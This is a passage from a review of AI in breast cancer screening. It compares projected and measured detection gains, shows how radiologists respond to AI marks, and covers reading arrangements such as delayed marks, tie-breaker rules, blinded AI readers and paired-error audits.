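The other common use of AI with both a projected and a measured gain is as a second reader. In British records, replacing the second reader with Google's system raised detection by 17.7% before arbitration. De Vries and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial in which a radiologist and AI read together, detection rose by 4% and recalls fell by 4%. The Swedish gain was measured after arbitration, when Warren and colleagues saw human arbitrators discard most of the extra cancers the AI had found.

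Manisha Bahl's group in Boston projected that AI might catch up to a third of interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis. The group later compared tomosynthesis screening before and after introducing AI, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI approach could improve DBT efficiency*. Sensitivity rose from 82.3% to 85.9% and missed cancers fell from 1.2 to 1.1 per 1,000 examinations, but neither change was significant. Radiologists also began reading thicker image slabs, and so fewer images, which may have reduced sensitivity.

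| Use of the software | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| CAD for one reader | About 20% more cancers found, by Burhenne and colleagues | 9.3% more in one-sitting studies, under 2% before and after adoption |
| AI marks on tomosynthesis, Boston | Up to a third fewer interval cancers | Missed cancers 1.2 to 1.1 per 1,000, not significant |
| AI triage and marks, Sweden | 4.7% to 19.3% fewer interval cancers | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
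| AI as second reader | 17.7% more cancers found, British records | 4% more, Swedish trial |

The measured gain is smaller than the highest projection in every row, but it is close to zero only in the first two. The rows are loosely matched because the countries and software differ, and the Swedish interval-cancer data are too sparse to show that the projection was wrong. The pattern is still consistent with the reading experiments. Modern AI helps screening programmes find more cancers, but projections that leave out the reader's response overestimate the gain.

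### Simulations in which the AI sways the reader

A projection can include the reader's response to the AI if the analyst supplies a rule for it. Researchers working with the screening programme in Victoria, Australia, did this using records from 149,105 screening examinations and their own AI reader. When the reader and the AI disagreed, the simulation switched the reader's decision to the AI's in a set share of cases, which the researchers varied from none to half. One version switched decisions only when the AI was right, another only when it was wrong, and a third in either case.

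Ordinary double reading with arbitration found 79.8% of cancers in those records, and an average single radiologist found 66.3%. A single radiologist who accepted half of the AI's valid corrections would find 74.6%, a gain of about eight percentage points, while one who accepted half of its errors would find 62.6%, a loss of nearly four.

The AI's influence on readers affected triage more than it affected AI as a second reader. Without that influence, triage found 77.2% of cancers, less than double reading, because most women had only one reader. If readers accepted half of the AI's valid corrections, triage beat double reading by 3.4 points, and if they accepted half of its errors, it fell 6.7 points short. Readers would have to accept about 15% of the valid corrections for triage to match double reading. MASAI used a similar arrangement and found more cancers than double reading, so its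 readers probably benefited from the scores and marks and lost less sensitivity than in the worst case.

In the simulation, AI as a second reader found 82.3% of cancers when it did not influence arbitrators. Arbitrators would have to adopt the AI's view in roughly 30% or more of disagreements for sensitivity to fall below that of ordinary double reading. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers gave up about 45% of the correct recalls they had made unaided on cancers the AI missed. In the City University comparison, readers gave up about a third of such recalls. These readers were looking at the AI's marks rather than arbitrating, so the figures do not transfer directly, but they show that the upper range of influence in the simulation is realistic.

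The simulated arbitrator is also too accurate, catching 97.5% of cancers regardless of how hard they are to detect. That rate comes from past arbitration of disagreements between two human readers. Cancers flagged only by the AI are likely to be fainter than the ones in those disagreements, and Warren's arbitrators dismissed many of them. Lowering the simulated arbitrator's rate for these cancers would remove much of the 2.5-point lead that the simulation gives to AI as a second reader.

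Other models leave out the reader's response to the AI. *Cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced breast cancer screening in Iran* assumes that the radiologist and the AI read independently, and counts a woman as positive if either flags her. Its estimates of benefit therefore depend on the assumptions that the reading experiments contradict. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, shows that results can also depend on which reader the AI replaces. Second readers in the Danish programme were more experienced and more accurate than first readers, so the researchers expected fewer cancers to be detected when the AI replaced the second reader than when it replaced the first.

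### Two studies in one month

In a July 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed. A week later, the same journal published a study that seemed to show the opposite. Pesapane, the breast radiologist who compared them, thinks both results are real and that the reader's behaviour reconciles them. Differences in study design also explain much of the contrast.

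Matthew McCabe of DeepHealth, which sells the software, led the second study. According to the company's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the study covered more than 577,000 mammograms read by 95 radiologists at 109 American sites. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the software was introduced and 4.99 with it. Breast specialists using the software found about as many (4.76), and their results did not change significantly after it was introduced.

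General radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% instead of 9.06%, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. The published figures are statistically adjusted and do not multiply out exactly, but they imply that about seven to nine of every 100 extra recalls found a cancer, roughly twice the usual yield. The software helped these radiologists choose which women to recall, as well as making them more cautious.

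The gain came from the whole workflow, which included a second review. If the AI rated an examination as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, the software sent the examination to a breast specialist. This step, called Safeguard Review, works like selective double reading and recovers some of the marks a general radiologist dismisses. McCabe and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the marks, and they acknowledged that knowing about the review may have changed radiologists' recall decisions. According to DeepHealth, the study compared performance before and after the workflow started, so some of the increase may be the first-year effect that Nishikawa described, in which readers find cancers that had been missed before. The study had no data on interval cancers, so it cannot show how many cancers were still missed.

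The detection rate of 4.99 is net of any cancers that general radiologists overlooked because the AI had left them unmarked. Taib and colleagues measured only those cancers, in a set of cases chosen to include many of them. The example with 20 hard cancers shows how both results can hold. The AI misses 15 of the 100 cancers, and a reader working alone finds six of those. If the reader misses 45% of the six when working with the AI, as the median reader did in Taib's experiment, about three cancers are lost. The AI also marks 11 cancers that the reader would have missed, and if the reader acts on half of those marks, about five or six are gained.

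The reader and the software together then find about 83 of the 100 cancers, compared with 80 for the reader alone, 91 by the overlap estimate and 97 by the independent-detection estimate. If the reader acts on 29% of the marks, as in Nishikawa's reader study, the gain shrinks to half a cancer. Below about 25%, the reader would do better without the software.

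## Reading arrangements that keep the reader's judgement independent

In the example with 20 hard cancers, the reader and the AI together find about eight fewer cancers than the overlap estimate. A better reading arrangement could recover some of these eight, but it can do little about the nine cancers that neither the unaided reader nor the AI detects.

Most of the arrangements that researchers have tried keep the AI's output from the reader until the reader has made a judgement.

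### Marks shown after the reader's own search

If the AI marks appear only after the reader has searched the image, they cannot draw attention away from the rest of the breast during that search, and the absence of a mark cannot reassure the reader too early. The reader should therefore miss fewer of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Melina Kunar of the University of Warwick tested this in two experiments with 20 participants each. They were about 19 years old on average and had never read a mammogram. Kunar pasted one of four cancers into normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognise all four. In each session they saw 1,000 images. Of the 100 with cancer, 60 had a red box correctly marking it, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

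In one session of the second experiment, the boxes were visible from the start. In the other, participants gave an answer, then saw the boxes and answered again. Showing the boxes later cut misses from 29% to 21%, and false alarms did not change significantly.

That average combines three different results. When the box was in the right place, the delay increased misses from 6% to 11%. When there was no box, the delay made no significant difference. The whole gain came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place.

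This gain may not be real, because participants only said whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who had overlooked the cancer could see a box on harmless tissue, switch to "present" and be counted as correct. Kunar acknowledges that some participants may have responded to the wrong spot. She concluded that they were trusting the box rather than searching again, because the second answer took 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. The delay did not clearly help with cancers that had no box, which are a better test of whether it protects the reader's own search.

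Making an independent first judgement may cause the extra misses on correctly marked cancers, since Kunar suggests that people who have already committed to an answer tend to defend it. If radiologists did the same with an AI that marks 85 of 100 cancers, and missed five more per 100 marked cancers, they would miss about four more of those 85. Delaying the AI's marks would then be worthwhile only if it helped them find more than four of the 15 unmarked cancers they would otherwise miss.

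The experiment gives little indication of how large these effects are in radiologists, who look for many kinds of cancer and take around half a minute per examination instead of a second or two. The randomised Dutch experiment in Gommers's thesis is more relevant. Radiologists in that experiment did better when marks were shown on request than when they were displayed throughout, although they could see the AI's risk category from the start.

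Marks shown on request help only if readers ask for them. In Kunar's first experiment, participants could ask to see the boxes after their first answer, and they did so on 34% of images. They were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. Compared with boxes that appeared automatically, the optional boxes raised misses from 26% to 32% and cut false alarms from 30% to 17%. Participants answered about 14% of the images in under a fifth of a second, so some were barely looking at them.

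Delayed marks also make reading take longer, because the reader has to look at the image twice. Expecting help can weaken the first look, as Nishikawa feared. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who got no marks.

### Warning readers that the AI makes mistakes

Three further Warwick experiments, published in 2023, tested warning people about the drawbacks of computer marks, which takes almost no effort. Each experiment had 40 participants. The researchers told half of them that the marks help people find cancers, and warned the other half about the drawbacks. In the first experiment, warning participants that an incorrect mark could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference.

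In the second experiment, the researchers told the warned group that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them. This group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark, and found as many of the correctly marked cancers as the other group. They had therefore become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, not just more cautious.

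Half of the images in that experiment contained cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancer in only 10% of images, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. No warning in any of the experiments significantly helped participants find cancers without a box. The warnings made participants more sceptical of the boxes they saw, which does not help them find cancers that were not boxed.

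Clinics could not use the stronger warning as it stands, because it tells readers not to use the software. The comparison group had also been encouraged to rely on the boxes, which probably widened the difference. Evidence from doctors is less encouraging. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations, despite 20 hours of AI training.

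### Two separate judgements and a tie-breaker

The AI's output cannot sway a reader who never sees it, but the programme then needs a rule for cases where the two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested one. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

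One study compared a tie-breaker rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. It used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Two of the datasets covered skin cancer, two covered lesions in colonoscopy, and the rest covered online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The tie-breaker rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

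The gain comes from how the two arrangements settle disagreements:

| When person and AI disagree | Share of all cases | One person with AI advice is right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who have already formed a view mostly keep it, whether or not the AI is right. A second person has no earlier view to defend, so the tie-breaker rule gains about 8 points of accuracy when the AI is right and loses about 4 when it is wrong. The rule addresses people's tendency to dismiss correct advice, but it helps only if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the first person. When the AI was wrong, the rule was 17 points less accurate than people working without AI.

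The rule requires a second human judgement in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker was weak, so Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled people.

None of the datasets involved mammograms. The researchers also simulated the tie-breakers from decisions that people had made alone, without knowing that anyone disagreed. A real arbitrator usually knows that there is a dispute, and often knows who flagged the case.

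In screening, the rule is more cautious than it looks. If the first and second reader have the same sensitivity and all misses are independent, then

combined sensitivity = Sh × Sm + [Sh × (1 − Sm) + (1 − Sh) × Sm] × Sh

With a reader at 80% sensitivity and an AI at 85%, this gives 91%. In the example with 20 hard cancers, the result falls to 83% because the second reader finds the hard ones no more easily than the first. The table compares this rule with others, using the earlier false-alarm rates of 4% for a reader and 8% for the AI and assuming that false alarms are independent.

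| Rule | Cancers found out of 100 | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 80 | 4% |
| Recall if either flags the woman | 91 | 12% |
| Second reader settles disagreements | 83 | 0.8% |
| Recall only if both flag the woman | 74 | 0.3% |

The tie-breaker rule finds about as many cancers as a reader who sees the marks and acts on half of the useful ones, and it recalls far fewer healthy women. The second reader reads about 11% of examinations. A programme could lower the thresholds to find more cancers, in exchange for some of the recalls it had avoided.

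Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse the two simplest rules in the table mathematically. They note that requiring both the reader and the AI to flag a case may be more accurate when a disease is rare, and accepting a flag from either may be more accurate when it is common. But accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad, and screening programmes do not.

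### Blinded AI readers in live screening

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested separate judgements in a working programme. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each assessed every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a woman, a consensus panel of radiologists discussed her case. Because the researchers had all three assessments, they could work out what any combination of readers would have found.

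Pairing one radiologist with the AI increased detection by 4% (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%). The gain is small, but the arrangement also removes one of the two human readings.

The initial readings were independent, but the recall decision was not. Radiology Business's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that 5,489 women went to the panel and 1,348 were recalled. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that the panel recalled AI-flagged women about a third as often as radiologist-flagged ones, so the panel, rather than the first reader, was now dismissing the AI's findings. According to AuntMinnie, the trial's first results had also raised the opposite concern, that radiologists sometimes agreed too readily when the AI was wrong.

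*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in Germany, where AI was added to two radiologists instead of replacing one. Among 15,356 women, the AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, increasing detections by 9.5%. The nine invasive cancers were all of the slowest-growing subtype, so finding them early may matter less than the percentage suggests.

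The German radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings, but they did see them at the consensus conference. The researchers warn that what the radiologists learned there may have influenced their later readings. Even when each reading is blinded, readers can gradually form an opinion of the software.

### Alerts after a normal reading

The "safety net" in PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, also lets the radiologist judge first. Its alerts are rare, so radiologists are less likely to dismiss them out of habit.

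The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group (1.5%) as suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already found 1,726 of these suspicious, so no alert was needed. They accepted 48% of the other 2,233 alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis (204 in all). Early CAD systems, by comparison, placed hundreds of false marks for every cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

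In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The study was not randomised, however, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some opened the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and read the others in their usual one. The researchers had not planned for this but corrected for it by weighting the examinations. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which would never have caused harm.

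The "normal" tag is visible in the worklist, which makes the reader's judgement less independent. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all others. Clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the software could not record reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how much of the difference the tag caused.

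There is weak evidence that the tag may lead radiologists to miss some cancers. The AI also sorted the control group's examinations, but its results did not appear in the radiologists' viewer. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI classified as normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 among 154,891 such examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

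The 16 missing cancers may mean that radiologists looked less carefully at tagged examinations, but the difference could be due to chance, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups. Some control-group radiologists had probably seen the tag in the worklist too. Radiologists recalled tagged women about equally often in both groups (1.2% with AI, 1.1% without), so the tag did not simply make them recall fewer women. Even if the tag made radiologists miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to the detection of many more. The missed cancers that matter most will appear only in the follow-up.

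### Lower marking thresholds

Lowering the AI's threshold can also reduce the harm from unmarked cancers, because fewer cancers go unmarked. It doesn't change the reading arrangement, but it increases the number of false marks.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, tested an AI at two thresholds, a stricter one that matched the first human reader's specificity and a looser one that matched that reader's sensitivity. The researchers then simulated replacing the first reader with the AI.

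| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the AI alone | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity with a human second reader and arbitration | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Women sent to arbitration | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Lowering the threshold raised the AI's sensitivity by 5.1 percentage points but raised the programme's by only 1.6. The human reader had already found many of the cancers that the AI flagged only at the lower threshold, and arbitration dismissed others. Recalls rose by about a fifth.

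The German third-reader study shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The researchers estimated the effect of having the AI also flag masses with the second-highest score and ignore weak calcium findings. Its sensitivity would have risen from 88.7% to 93.0%, and the number of women it flagged from 1,223 to 1,759. The two radiologists had already found all five added cancers, so the change would have protected women only if the AI had replaced one of the radiologists. The researchers also chose the change after seeing which cancers the AI had missed.

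An AI threshold low enough to mark almost every cancer flags more women than a clinic can handle. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which women the AI classified as clear almost never had cancer. However, the AI would have nearly doubled the radiologists' recall rate. Extra marks also make reading take longer and give readers more reason to dismiss the correct ones.

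A threshold that works on old images may not work in the clinic. When Google's system ran on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, its scores shifted enough that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Cancers both miss, and false alarms that add up

None of these arrangements helps with a cancer that both the reader and the AI miss. A delayed mark or an alert can only point to something the AI has detected. A tie-breaking second reader sees only disputed cases, and so never sees a cancer that the first reader and the AI both overlook. Campagner and colleagues state this as a formal condition that, under any rule that accepts the answer on which person and AI agree, the final decision is never right when both are wrong. Lowering the AI's threshold turns some shared misses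 into cancers that only the AI flags, but a person then has to accept a faint finding. Detecting the rest requires another reader who misses different cases, or a different kind of image.

If the reader and the AI judge separately and every woman flagged by either is recalled, the reader can't overlook a cancer because the AI left it unmarked, or dismiss the AI's marks. But the false alarms from both also lead to recalls, so programmes have a panel review flagged women first. In the German third-reader study, adding the AI's flags raised the number of women discussed at the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 extra discussions for each extra cancer. Recalls rose from 689 to 838, or about 15 for each extra cancer. The panel kept most of the false alarms from becoming recalls, but only by overruling the AI in most cases, and some of the women it did not recall may have had cancer.

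### An audit of errors on the same cases

A clinic can measure how much its readers' errors overlap with its AI's before it chooses an arrangement. Amoei and colleagues proposed a "paired-error audit" for this in October 2026. They were writing about language models that advise on diagnosis, but the audit applies to any clinician and AI that judge the same cases.

Clinicians first record their diagnoses without the AI. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the AI on the same information, compare both answers with a reference standard, and sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong.

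In their worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The hospital observes 1.5%, about twice as many, with a confidence interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit in advance, for example 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. The first limit would be about 0.86% here, which this pair exceeds.

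The test is very strict. In the example, the errors have a correlation of only 0.10, far below the 0.4 or so found in mammography, and the AI is right on 84% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, so it could still prevent many mistakes. The researchers calculate that even a clinician and an AI with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. It seems better to use the audit to measure how many of the clinician's errors the AI could correct than to treat it as a pass mark.

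A screening programme would need a much larger audit because the concern there is missed cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 1,000 cancers means screening about 167,000 women and following them for years to count the cancers everybody missed.

The first audit measures only shared difficulty, because the clinicians work without the AI. It shows how many of their errors the AI could catch, but not how many it will catch once they see its output. Amoei and colleagues therefore say that the hospital must repeat the audit with clinicians using the AI, to see whether they now miss more of the cases it gets wrong and whether they act on its correct answers. The City University studies of CAD did something close to both rounds, and the 2004 set and the randomised trial gave different results in the second.

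Hospitals would also have to repeat the audit after every significant software update, which is difficult when vendors update often. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published even a first audit of a language model using its own cases.
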